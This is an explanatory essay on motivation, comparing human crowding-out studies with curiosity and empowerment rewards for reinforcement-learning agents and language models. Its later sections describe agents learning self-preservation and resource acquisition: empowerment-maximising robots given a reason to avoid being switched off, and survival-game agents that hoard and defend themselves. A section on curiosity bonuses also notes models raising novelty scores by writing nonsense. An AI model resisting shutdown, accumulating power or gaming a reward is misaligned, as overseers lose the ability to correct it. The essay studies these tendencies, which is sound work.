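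An employer may care more about how well people work than about how they spend a free eight minutes. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples with more than 212,000 people from schools, workplaces and sport or exercise. Intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at between 0.21 and 0.45, which means that it accounts for roughly 4% to 20% of the differences in performance between people. The correlation held whether or not there were incentives. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity.

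When pay depended directly on performance, intrinsic motivation mattered less to how well people performed. This resembles crowding-out, but people's interest may not have fallen. If a warehouse pays by the box, even a bored worker has a reason to pack quickly, so the results of bored and keen workers will be closer together.

### Fines, gifts and gym visits

Economists adopted and broadened the idea. Promberger and Marteau explain that psychologists look at what people do after a reward has stopped, while economists speak of crowding-out whenever an incentive backfires, usually while it is still in place. Examples include a payment that makes people do less of something and a fine that makes them do more of it.

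The best-known case concerns parents who collected their children late from day-care. In *A Fine is a Price* (1998; final version 2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private centres in Haifa, Israel. They counted late parents for four weeks. Six centres then introduced a small fine for lateness, while the other four did not. Lateness at the six centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high when they dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

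The result of fining late parents has little to do with losing interest in an activity, because few parents collect their children on time for enjoyment. More likely, they had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned extra time into something they could buy. They could also see from the fine the worst that would happen if they were late, which they may not have known before.

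The evidence is also thinner than the study's fame suggests. The study covered just ten centres, and *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) notes that the original data consisted only of weekly averages for each centre. Those averages can't show whether many parents were occasionally late or a few were late nearly every day.

In a Swiss survey, the share of people willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby dropped from about 50% to about 25% when the question included compensation. Here too, the offer of payment weakened a sense of duty rather than enjoyment of an activity.

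Matthew Chao's 2017 study of charity seems more reliable. Chao worked with a non-profit that raised money by post, and found that fewer people donated when the letter offered a thank-you gift. In an online version, the gift reduced donations only when it was visually prominent. Chao suggests that the gift draws attention away from people's reasons for giving. FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists a successful replication from 2024 by Felix Holzmeister and colleagues. That project repeated online experiments, so it supports the online result more directly than the postal one.

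Promberger and Marteau found no evidence of crowding-out in medicine. It should worry people most there, because a programme that pays smokers to quit could leave them less willing to quit without pay. In a review of 19 trials, smokers with a financial incentive quit at higher rates while it lasted and did no worse than other smokers afterwards. College students who had been paid to go to the gym went more often than a comparison group after the payments stopped, perhaps because they had formed a habit. Smokers have little enthusiasm for quitting, and people who avoid the gym have little for exercise, so payment has little interest to weaken. This fits what laboratory studies found about dull tasks.

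### Why would payment put people off?

Lepper and his colleagues explained their result by self-perception, the idea that people don't have direct access to all their motives and partly infer them from what they do and why they seem to be doing it. A child who draws without expecting a prize concludes that drawing is fun, while one who draws for a certificate concludes that the certificate was the point. This explains why surprise certificates do no harm, since the children didn't know about them while they were drawing.

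This explanation is less convincing for very young children. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2008 that toddlers of about 20 months nearly always helped an adult who had dropped something or couldn't reach it. Some toddlers then received a toy each time they helped, while others got praise or no response. Later, those who had received toys helped less than the rest. Children who can barely talk are unlikely to have reasoned about why they helped.

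Deci's explanation, which he and Ryan developed into self-determination theory, involves less reasoning. A reward that controls people makes them feel less free and weakens their interest, while one that shows them they are good at something strengthens it. This explains why praise usually helps and why payment for turning up has no effect on interest. In a 1983 experiment, Ryan and two colleagues praised some people in a controlling way, and the praise failed to increase their interest. This result is good support for the theory, because a simpler theory in which praise is pleasant and payment is not would not have predicted it.

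The theory is harder to test with prizes for good performance, which are both controlling and informative. A defender can attribute a drop in interest to the prize's controlling effect and a rise to the information it gives. Neither result can count against the theory unless researchers measure beforehand how controlling the prize feels.

Economists have an explanation that doesn't involve feelings about freedom. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) models a manager who knows more about a task than the worker does, so the worker can learn something about the task from an offer of pay. The worker's gain from making an effort is θV, where θ can stand for the chance of success and V for what success is worth to the worker. The worker's cost of effort is c.

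Suppose θ is 0.6 and V is 10, so the expected gain is 6. The worker thinks the task is equally likely to be pleasant (c = 2) or unpleasant (c = 8), so the expected value of c is 5. The expected net gain is 6 − 5 = 1, so the worker will do the task without pay.

Now the manager offers a bonus of 3 for doing it. If managers offer bonuses only for unpleasant tasks, the worker learns that the cost is 8, and the net gain is 6 + 3 − 8 = 1. The worker is no more willing than before, because what the offer revealed about the task cancels out the bonus. Later the manager withdraws the bonus. The worker still believes that the task costs 8, so the net gain is 6 − 8 = −2, and the worker refuses to do something they would once have done for free. This is why Bénabou and Tirole describe incentives as weak reinforcers in the short run and negative ones in the long run.

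In the model, a manager with an unpleasant task does better by offering a bonus than by keeping quiet, because workers have some information of their own. Suppose colleagues warn 80% of workers when the task is unpleasant and wrongly warn 20% when it is pleasant. A worker who has been warned expects a cost of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 and won't do the task unpaid. If the job is worth 5 to the manager, keeping quiet about an unpleasant task earns 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average, while paying the bonus earns 5 − 3 = 2. With a pleasant task, keeping quiet earns 4 and paying still earns 2, so only the manager with the unpleasant task wants to pay. If workers also drew conclusions from the manager's silence, the manager would sometimes keep quiet about an unpleasant task, but an offer of pay would still suggest that the task is unpleasant.

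This model fits the nuclear waste survey well, since an offer of compensation suggests that there is something to compensate for. It fits Deci's students much less well, because they had already spent a whole session on the puzzles before anyone mentioned money and knew better than the experimenter whether they liked them. The same is true of children who had been drawing for fun for weeks. The model matters for the question of drives because it produces the full pattern in an agent with no love of the task and no need for autonomy. The worker only updates a belief about how burdensome the task is, so a fall in unpaid effort after payment doesn't prove that the agent started with a special inner motive.

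In a 2010 study in Japan, described by Ryan and colleagues, Kou Murayama and three colleagues used brain imaging to try to settle whether people lose enjoyment or only change their minds. Participants played an enjoyable stopwatch game in a scanner. In the first session, half of them knew they would earn money for each success, while the rest received a comparable sum as a surprise at the end. In the second session, nobody could earn anything for playing well. After each session, participants could keep playing during a free period outside the scanner.

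The people who had played for money spent less of their free time on the game. While they were earning, success produced more activity in their striatum and midbrain, parts of the brain's reward network, than it did in the other group. After the money stopped, success produced less activity in these regions than it did in the other group. People with less activity there also tended to play less in the free period.

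The paid players' brains responded less to succeeding at the game, which counts against the idea that they had merely got tired of the game in general or were misreporting their feelings. The weaker response could still come from disappointment that a win which earned money last time now earns nothing, even in someone who likes the game as much as ever.

### Interest is not a drive for power

The unpaid groups in these experiments went on with puzzles, drawings and stopwatch games when they could have done something else, which refutes the view that people work at something only as long as someone pays them. People even underestimate how well they will manage without pay for performance, as *People underestimate their capability to motivate themselves without performance-based extrinsic incentives* (Kuratomi, Johnsen and colleagues, 2022) found. In its first experiment, 50 adults spent about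 20 minutes typing words that other words brought to mind, for a small fixed fee. They predicted that their enjoyment would be 3.31 on a seven-point scale, but afterwards rated it 4.15. Such underestimates may be one reason why the idea that learners need outside rewards feels so obvious.

The unpaid learners could still have had drives. Murayama's volunteers showed activity in the reward network when they succeeded, even without money at stake. Bardach and Murayama argue that learning is itself a reward, and that the brain processes it partly with the same machinery it uses for food and money. Deci and Ryan explain intrinsic motivation by psychological needs for competence, autonomy and connection with other people, which they compare to hunger and thirst. Both pairs of researchers think people learn because learning satisfies something.

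It is harder to say whether that something has a limit. Bardach and Murayama describe curiosity as a loop in which each answer makes people aware of further gaps in their knowledge, so they want to learn more. This is as close as the psychologists come to describing an acquisitive drive. But Bardach and Murayama also allow that someone who learns more about a topic may decide it isn't important and stop. Observing a student for eight minutes can't show how long such a loop would continue, and the payment studies weren't designed to test that.

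These experiments provide even less evidence about power. Nobody in Deci's laboratory could gain money, allies or influence by going on with the puzzles during the break. The need for autonomy in these experiments seems to be a desire to decide what to do oneself, rather than to control what others do. A student who resents being paid by the puzzle can satisfy that need by picking up a magazine. Whether rewards can weaken a language model's existing values is a separate question, since training changes the model directly and doesn't have to offer it anything.

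## Game-playing agents rewarded for curiosity

Engineers can write curiosity into a program as a formula and let it run through billions of frames of a video game, whereas Deci could watch a student's interest in a puzzle for only eight minutes. They started doing this mostly because in some games an agent acting at random almost never scores.

### Why rare rewards defeat random play

Trial and error can't work until random actions earn a reward, because the training algorithm has nothing to strengthen before then. If an agent has four possible actions and scores only by picking the right one ten times in a row, random play will succeed about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). If the sequence is twice as long, the odds fall to about one in a trillion.

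In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of chambers, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding deadly obstacles. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimated that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

The usual remedy is to add a second reward:

r = r_ext + b × r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward from the game, r_int is an intrinsic reward for exploring, and b sets how much exploring counts. The agent may never get out of the first room if b is too small, and it may ignore the score if b is too large.

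The simplest intrinsic reward shrinks each time the agent returns to the same place. If the reward is r_int = 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, the agent gets 1 for its first visit to a room and 0.1 for its hundredth. But in a game with moving enemies, the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every screen would count as new. Researchers therefore needed a measure of novelty that takes into account how similar a screen is to earlier ones.

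### Three formulas for curiosity

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) had an agent predict the result of each action and gave it a larger reward when its prediction was worse. Having the agent predict every pixel would be a mistake, because an agent near a tree could earn rewards forever by watching the leaves move in the wind.

To avoid this, Pathak and colleagues trained a network to reduce each screen to a short list of numbers, called features. They trained it on a side task: given the features of two consecutive screens, work out which action the agent took between them. Moving leaves don't help with that task, so the network has no reason to represent them. The reward calculation then has four steps:

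1. The network computes the features of the current screen.
2. The agent acts, and another network predicts the features of the next screen.
3. The next screen appears, and the first network computes its actual features.
4. The reward is r_int = (η/2) × (distance between predicted and actual features)², where η is a scaling factor.

Suppose the network predicts two features as (0.2, 0.9) and their actual values are (0.6, 0.6). The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is half that, 0.125. The network is then trained on this error, so the same event produces a smaller reward next time.

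Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured novelty without predicting the future. They gave one network random settings and never trained it, so it turns each screen into a meaningless but fixed list of numbers. A second network trains on the screens the agent has visited, learning to reproduce the first network's list for each one. The agent's reward is the second network's squared error, which is larger on unfamiliar screens.

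A third approach rewards learning progress. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the pioneers of artificial curiosity, proposed it in 1991, soon after proposing rewards for prediction error, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others later developed it for robots. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, write it like this:

r_int = log p_after − log p_before

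Before the agent learns from an observation, its model gives that observation probability p_before. After the agent learns from it, the model gives the same observation probability p_after. The reward is log₂(p_after / p_before), so a rise from 0.25 to 0.5 gives a reward of 1 bit, and learning nothing gives 0. The drawback is the computation needed to update the model and test it again at every step. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to do this.

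### What the curious agents did

Burda and colleagues tested the copying-error bonus on six Atari games in which rewards are rare. For comparison, they ran the same learning algorithm with no bonus and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. The next-screen version used random features instead of the features Pathak's team had trained. The table gives average final scores.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | Copying error | Average human |
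| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The score on Montezuma's Revenge was a record in 2018 for a program without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The copying-error bonus made a large difference in three of the six games and little or no difference in the others. No version earned any points in Pitfall!.

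The agents also did surprisingly well without extrinsic reward. On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded only for copying error consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. The best score in this setting was 6,700, although the agent received no reward for scoring points. The agent picked up keys because they opened doors to new rooms.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), published two months earlier, describes agents trained with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents outscored random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features used. Random play is a weak baseline, and in a few games the agents scored below it. The researchers suggest that curiosity works well in games partly because designers arrange them to lead players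 from one new thing to the next. In Breakout, for example, each brick the ball destroys leaves a less familiar pattern, so an agent looking for surprises also scores points.

These agents learned to avoid dying, even though the researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of a game. Death only sent them back to the start, which they had seen many times and could predict well. This is a small case of instrumental convergence, in which training reinforced survival because it helped the agents find surprises.

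But curiosity also drew agents towards danger. Once the copying-error agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or slipped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that it still received a bonus for these moments because they were rare in its experience.

The agent was also bad at saving resources. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two locked doors, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut and save the keys. The agent usually used its keys too early and only occasionally found the solution by chance. Saving keys would have led it to more new rooms, but it didn't learn to do this from the curiosity bonus. This is some evidence that a curiosity reward doesn't automatically produce hoarding, though a more far-sighted agent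 might have worked out that keys were worth keeping. The games also had no money, allies or rivals, so we can't tell from them what a curious agent would do if it could gain real power.

### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck watching anything random. The standard example is a television showing static, which keeps producing rewards because the agent can never learn to predict it.

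A fair coin illustrates the problem. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is (1 − 0.5)² = (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The reward is therefore 0.25 on every flip, however many times the agent has flipped the coin, so it could do well by flipping coins indefinitely.

Learning progress on the coin falls to zero. Suppose an agent starts with no idea whether the coin is biased. After ten flips, half of them heads, the next flip still changes the agent's estimate a little, and its reward is about 0.11 bits. After a thousand flips, the reward for the next one is about 0.001 bits. Once the agent knows the coin is fair, p_after equals p_before and the reward is zero.

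Elmoznino and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure surprise as −log p_before and show that average surprise is the sum of what the agent learns about how its world works and the randomness that would remain even if it knew exactly how the world works. The first part runs out as the agent learns, but the randomness does not shrink.

The problem explains the score of 400 on Montezuma's Revenge in the table. To stop programs from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the researchers had set the game to repeat the previous action at random. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through the door. The agent trained on prediction error kept going back and forth between two rooms because the unpredictable outcome kept earning it rewards.

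The features that Pathak's team trained remove some kinds of noise, such as the moving leaves, but not noise that the agent causes. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change the picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that the trained features failed to filter out this "remote control" noise. This is probably because the picture helps reveal which action the agent took, so the network has to represent it.

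Whether a curiosity bonus fades depends on how it is calculated. A bonus based on prediction error fades for anything the agent can learn to predict, but never for noise. One based on copying error, the agent's error in reproducing the output of a fixed network, fades for any screen the agent has seen often enough, because the network always gives the same output for the same screen. A bonus based on learning progress fades both for what the agent has mastered and for what is impossible to learn.

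When the bonus for exploring one room fades, an unexplored room becomes more attractive by comparison. A level with 24 rooms eventually runs out of new ones, but the real world might not. A reward for learning progress can therefore fade for any particular object and still make the agent acquisitive, because the formula sets no total amount of knowledge beyond which further learning goes unrewarded.

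### Exploring without valuing information

Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that a machine can explore well without an intrinsic motive such as curiosity. He points out that kittens have to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into a kitten, whereas a robot cat could start with the skills of every robot cat before it. Curiosity similarly benefits only certain animals in certain environments. For example, the animal has to live long enough to use what it learns and be able to remember it.

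Gwern lists several things that could replace curiosity. Machines can learn from recordings of people, who have already tried many things, including foolish ones. They can also practise in simulations or pool the experience of a large fleet. Simple random variation might also be enough. Or each robot in a fleet could act on one theory of the world as if it were certain, like "zealous closed-minded fanatics", while the fleet learns from their successes and failures. The fleet would then explore without any individual robot being curious.

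A good planner can also explore only to earn more reward, without valuing information for its own sake. Suppose an office robot knows a machine whose coffee is worth 6 points a cup. A new machine makes coffee worth 10 with probability 0.4 and undrinkable coffee worth 0 otherwise. If the robot has only one cup left to fetch, it should use the old machine, because a cup from the new one is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. If it has ten cups to fetch, the old machine gives 60 in total. Trying the new one first gives 100 if it is good and 9 × 6 = 54 if it is bad, which averages 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 54 = 72.4. So the robot tries the new machine once and then has no reason to investigate further.

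The games support Gwern's argument only in part. His suggestion that random variation may be enough fails on games like Venture, where the program without a bonus scored nothing. Pathak and colleagues similarly found that curiosity was crucial in a maze from the game Doom when the agent started far from its goal. The agent received a single reward for finding a vest, which was up to about 350 steps away.

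His point about earlier experience is better supported. Salimans and Chen trained a program on Montezuma's Revenge from one recording of a successful game, starting each practice run at a point from which random play could reach the next reward. Burda and colleagues note that programs using expert demonstrations had matched or beaten human experts. Those programs needed no curiosity bonus, although they played an easier version of the game that never repeated actions at random. Someone still had to play the recorded game first, and that person may have been curious or may have just wanted a high score.

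Planning what to explore is harder in a problem that nobody has solved before. The coffee robot could plan its experiment because it knew the odds that the new machine was good. An agent entering Montezuma's Revenge for the first time doesn't know what is behind the doors, or even that doors exist. A novelty bonus is a crude substitute for that knowledge, and it may be the easiest way to train an agent until it knows enough to plan. Gwern's argument therefore shows that a capable agent doesn't have to value information for its own sake, but not that engineers can always train one without a curiosity reward.

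A trained agent may not want information, even if it needed the curiosity bonus to learn. The bonus, like the corridor robot's reward counter, is part of the training program, and engineers can remove it once the agent has learned to play.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Researchers now use similar bonuses when they train language models to reason. When a model earns rewards only for correct answers, it often settles on one way of solving problems too early and stops trying others. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a reward for answers that the model itself found surprising. Their measure of surprise, B, is the average of −log p over the words in an answer, where p is the probability the model gave to each word it wrote. The full reward is:

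r = r_ext + ω × min(|r_ext|/κ, α × B)

The weight ω corresponds to b in the earlier formula, and α scales the surprise. The limit |r_ext|/κ stops the model from making up for wrong answers by writing strange ones. If ω is 1, κ is 4 and a wrong answer scores −1, the bonus can raise that score to at most −0.75.

Dai and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and averaged its scores on four maths tests. It scored 48.2% both without a curiosity bonus and with one that stayed on throughout training. It scored highest, 50.6%, when the researchers used a strong bonus early on and then removed it. This suggests that curiosity helped the model at first but hindered it later, which is evidence against the idea that good reasoning depends on a permanent appetite for novelty. The gain is probably a little inflated, because the researchers compared four schedules for the bonus on the same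 tests they used to report the result.

In a later paper, *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) avoided rewarding strange mistakes by giving a novelty bonus only to correct answers that differed from the model's earlier ones. On six maths tests, this raised a small model's average score by 4.0 percentage points, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts by 4.2 points. When they also had the model restart hard problems from promising partial solutions, the gains grew to 4.9 and 6.8 points. On another small model, the full method produced gains of only 1.0 and 2.6 points.

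It is hard to say which of these bonuses works best. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and found no study that compares the bonuses on a shared set of tests. They also warn that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing nonsense.

Other researchers reward confidence instead of curiosity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes one camp that wants to make models less certain so that they try new strategies, and another that wants to make them more certain, on the grounds that they already know most of what they need. One method, Intuitor, uses the model's own confidence as its only reward. If both approaches can improve reasoning, then neither curiosity nor confidence is always necessary for it.

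### Is it curiosity at all?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, argue that researchers should stop calling these methods curious. In their view, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions it expects to learn from, and keep what it has learned after the original observations have left its context (the text the model can currently see). An agent with open-ended curiosity would also choose its own questions.

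By this standard, the CDE bonus measures the wrong thing, because it tracks how unusual the model's answer is, not whether the model has learned anything about the world. A model could write many different proofs of the same theorem and learn nothing from them. Amayuelas and colleagues make a similar point about research systems such as AlphaEvolve, which has found new algorithms by searching for programs with high scores. They praise its results but note that people still choose the problem and the measure of success. This is partly an argument about what "curious" means, but if they are right about how these systems work, it is also strong evidence that a machine can make discoveries without being curious in the traditional sense.

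One of their proposed tests would help distinguish curiosity from good planning. The experimenter offers an agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task, one of which would teach it more, and sees whether it prefers that one. An agent that valued information for its own sake would prefer it even if it could never use what it learned, but the coffee robot would not.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that language models learn from observations, because they can use their context to make better predictions. But they say that ordinary agents don't choose actions to improve those predictions, and lose the improvement when the context is gone.

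Elmoznino and colleagues tried to add the missing choice of which experiments to run. They trained a network to predict experimental results from earlier results in its context, and then froze it. They trained a separate policy to choose the experiments, using rewards computed from the network's predictions. One task was Mastermind, in which the player guesses a secret colour code and learns how close each guess was. With reliable feedback, a reward for surprise worked about as well as rewards based on learning progress. When one colour made the feedback partly random, the policy trained on surprise did worse than random guessing, while those trained on learning progress still did well.

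The method has a serious limit. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward of this kind can always measure information gain correctly in general environments, where one action can change what the next one does. Their positive results are for cases like Mastermind, where guesses don't change the secret code.

Their experiments also support part of Gwern's argument. In a task that involved estimating an unknown function, they rewarded another policy directly for how well the data it collected predicted the function at test points. It did about as well as the policies trained on learning progress. An agent can therefore learn which experiments to run from a reward for the final result, without a separate reward for each new piece of information.

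Another way to look for curiosity is to let models choose their own goals. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five language models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. The game had six potions, each with a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients. In each of 144 rounds, players chose a potion to attempt and then guessed its recipe. Afterwards they took a surprise test on all six. The people received no extra pay for learning recipes, but most gradually moved through the potions. On average, people brewed the potion they had chosen in 40% of rounds and got 64% right on the test.

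GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the free rounds but did worse on the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and keep repeating it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception, learning nearly every recipe and choosing goals somewhat as people did. Asking models to reason step by step narrowed the gap between the free rounds and the test for GPT-5 and Qwen, but barely changed which goals they chose.

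These models date from 2025, but a check with the newer GPT-5.4 led to the same conclusions. The models may have understood the game differently from the students, since repeating a known recipe is sensible for a player who thinks the aim is to brew as many potions as possible. Still, GPT-5 spent most of this game making potions it knew how to make, even though it could already solve difficult problems in mathematics and programming.

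## Agents rewarded for control over their own future

GPT-5 learned little by brewing potions it already knew, but it could reliably predict what its actions would do. Some researchers reward agents for having this kind of control over many possible outcomes. Their experiments directly test an acquisitive drive, because the reward measures power.

The idea dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, looked for one quantity that could guide any animal or machine. They suggested that sugar is good for a bacterium, high status for a chimpanzee and money for a person because each gives its owner more options. They called the quantity empowerment.

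### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's possible actions can carry into its later observations. Suppose an agent can turn a light switch on or off. If the light always follows the switch, someone who sees only the light can tell which the agent chose, and the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If the wire is broken, the observer can't tell anything about the choice from the light, and empowerment is 0 bits. If the light is wrong one time in ten, the observer can usually guess right but can't be sure, and empowerment is 0.53 bits.

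What an observation reveals about an action, on average, is their mutual information, I(A; S). Empowerment is its highest possible value:

E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

A is a sequence of actions over the next few steps, and S is what the agent observes at the end of it. H(S) is how unpredictable that observation is to someone who doesn't know the actions, and H(S|A) is how unpredictable it remains to someone who does. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) interprets the difference, H(S) − H(S|A), as a combination of variety and control: the agent needs many possible outcomes, and its actions have to determine which one it gets. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) gives the example of slippery ice, where empowerment is low because an agent can't control where it ends up.

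The "max" means that the formula uses the mix of actions that would carry the most information (engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel). Empowerment therefore measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, compare this to owning a corkscrew, which most people would want even with no bottle to open.

An agent rewarded for control gets no reward from the noisy television that traps some curious agents, because no action affects the static. If it has a remote control with 100 buttons, and each button reliably brings up a different picture, it has log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of control, even if none of the pictures is worth watching.

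### A robot on a grid

When every action has exactly one result, the formula for empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Suppose a robot on a large, empty grid senses only its own position. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stay put, and moving into a wall has no effect. The table shows how many cells the robot can reach and its empowerment in bits.

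| Where the robot is | 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead | 5 steps ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open cell, far from walls | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 61 cells, 5.93 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits |
| Anywhere, but switched off | 1 cell, 0 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits |

A robot that maximises empowerment will leave the corner for the open floor. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without any other goal. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death and say that maximising it gives an agent "a natural drive for death aversion". A robot walled into a single cell also scores 0, so the measure doesn't distinguish confinement from death.

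This robot would still have a reason to preserve itself after delivering coffee, unlike the coffee-fetching robot in LeCun's argument, which loses that reason once the coffee arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing in an open cell forever is worth 2.32 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 23.2 and being off is worth 0, whether or not the robot has delivered anything.

The reward for control has diminishing returns. Each additional bit requires doubling the number of outcomes the agent can bring about, so going from 5 outcomes to 10 adds as much reward as going from 5 million to 10 million. But the reward can keep growing until the agent can bring about everything it can sense.

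Which places the agent prefers depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. In a 10 × 10 maze that Klyubin and his colleagues studied, an agent looking five steps ahead can reach 11 cells from the most cramped positions (3.46 bits) and 46 from the best ones (5.52 bits). If it looks only one step ahead, the middle of a small locked room is as good as the middle of a field. If it looks 100 steps ahead, it can get from any cell to any other, so every cell is worth 6.64 bits and it has no reason to go anywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that nothing in the world stands out to them. Such an agent would still lose the 6.64 bits if someone switched it off.

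The choice of sensor matters just as much. Suppose a box stands next to the robot in the open, and the robot looks two steps ahead. If it can push the box and sense where the box is, it can bring about 16 different arrangements of itself and the box, or 4.00 bits. If it can push the box but not sense it, only its own 13 possible positions count (3.70 bits), as if the box weren't there. If the box is too heavy to move, the robot can't reach two of those positions, which leaves 11 (3.46 bits). So otherwise identical robots would approach the box, ignore it or avoid it, depending on what they can sense and how strong they are.

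Designers can direct an agent's attention by choosing which sensor its empowerment is calculated from. Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, define an "object sensor" that registers only the position of a can the robot has to put in a bin. Empowerment then measures control over the can alone. It also gives a way to compare tools, since a tool is useful if it lets the robot move the can to more places. Narrowing the sensor limits what the robot will try to control, but wouldn't make it accept being switched off, because a robot that is off can't move the can.

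### From counting cells to learning skills

Counting is only practical in tiny worlds. With five actions, there are 3,125 possible five-step sequences but about 95 trillion twenty-step ones. If an action can have several results, the computer also has to search for the best mix of sequences.

A way round this came from research on teaching agents skills without a task reward. In a 2018 paper, Benjamin Eysenbach and three colleagues gave the agent a randomly chosen label at the start of each practice run. A second network predicted the label from the states the agent visited. The agent's reward was higher when the prediction was better, so it learned to behave in a recognisably different way for each label. Simulated robots learned to run, jump and do flips this way, without being rewarded for any of those skills specifically.

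The reward compares the guess with pure chance:

r = log₂(q / p)

Here p is the probability of guessing the right label at random, and q is the probability that the second network assigns to that label. With eight equally likely labels, p is 1/8. The agent receives log₂ 8 = 3 bits if q is 1, 2 bits if q is 1/2, and 0 bits if q is 1/8, which is no better than chance.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, turned this into an estimate of empowerment. If an agent can carry out many distinguishable skills from a place, it has a lot of control there. The average skill reward from that place can't exceed the true empowerment there, but it may fall well below it if the agent hasn't learned the skills yet. They then trained a second policy with this estimate as its reward. In each practice run, the second policy moves the agent to a place with many options, and the agent then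 tries one of its skills from there.

They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a walled arena. The robot walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there when they measured control over its whole state, and walked to the ball when they measured control over only a ball. A simulated gripper moved behind some blocks, where it could knock them in any direction, and waited. Two older methods for maximising empowerment mostly failed at these tasks. One of them sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the robot could do the least with it.

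In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agent had no score to pursue, but it collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and made tools. It dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it built a rough house of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

This looks like instrumental convergence, with one reward for control leading to hoarding, tools, shelter and self-defence. The hoarding is less surprising than it seems, because Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, and an agent rewarded for control over its possessions will naturally collect things. They left out health and hunger because an agent rewarded for controlling those too might learn to starve itself on purpose, since being able to go hungry is also a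 kind of control. The self-defence is better evidence, because the inventory measure doesn't include enemies and the agent benefits from fighting them off only by staying alive to change what it owns.

### What the reward adds to learning

In Crafter, the empowerment agent typically unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements after a billion steps of training. The best earlier intrinsic exploration method managed about 5.5 with the same amount of training. So a reward for control can replace a score for a while, though the agent still missed about two-thirds of the achievements. Such a reward may also be a better substitute than novelty in a game where tools build on one another.

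Empowerment can also serve as a bonus on top of a task reward, like the curiosity bonuses in Atari games. Rasheed and colleagues used it in a task where the robot loses a point at every step until the can is in the bin. The quickest solution takes 15 steps and begins with a detour to fetch a picking tool. The task reward alone gives a robot learning by trial and error no reason to take the detour until it has completed the task with the tool at least once. A bonus for control over the can rewards the robot for fetching the tool even before it has completed the task.

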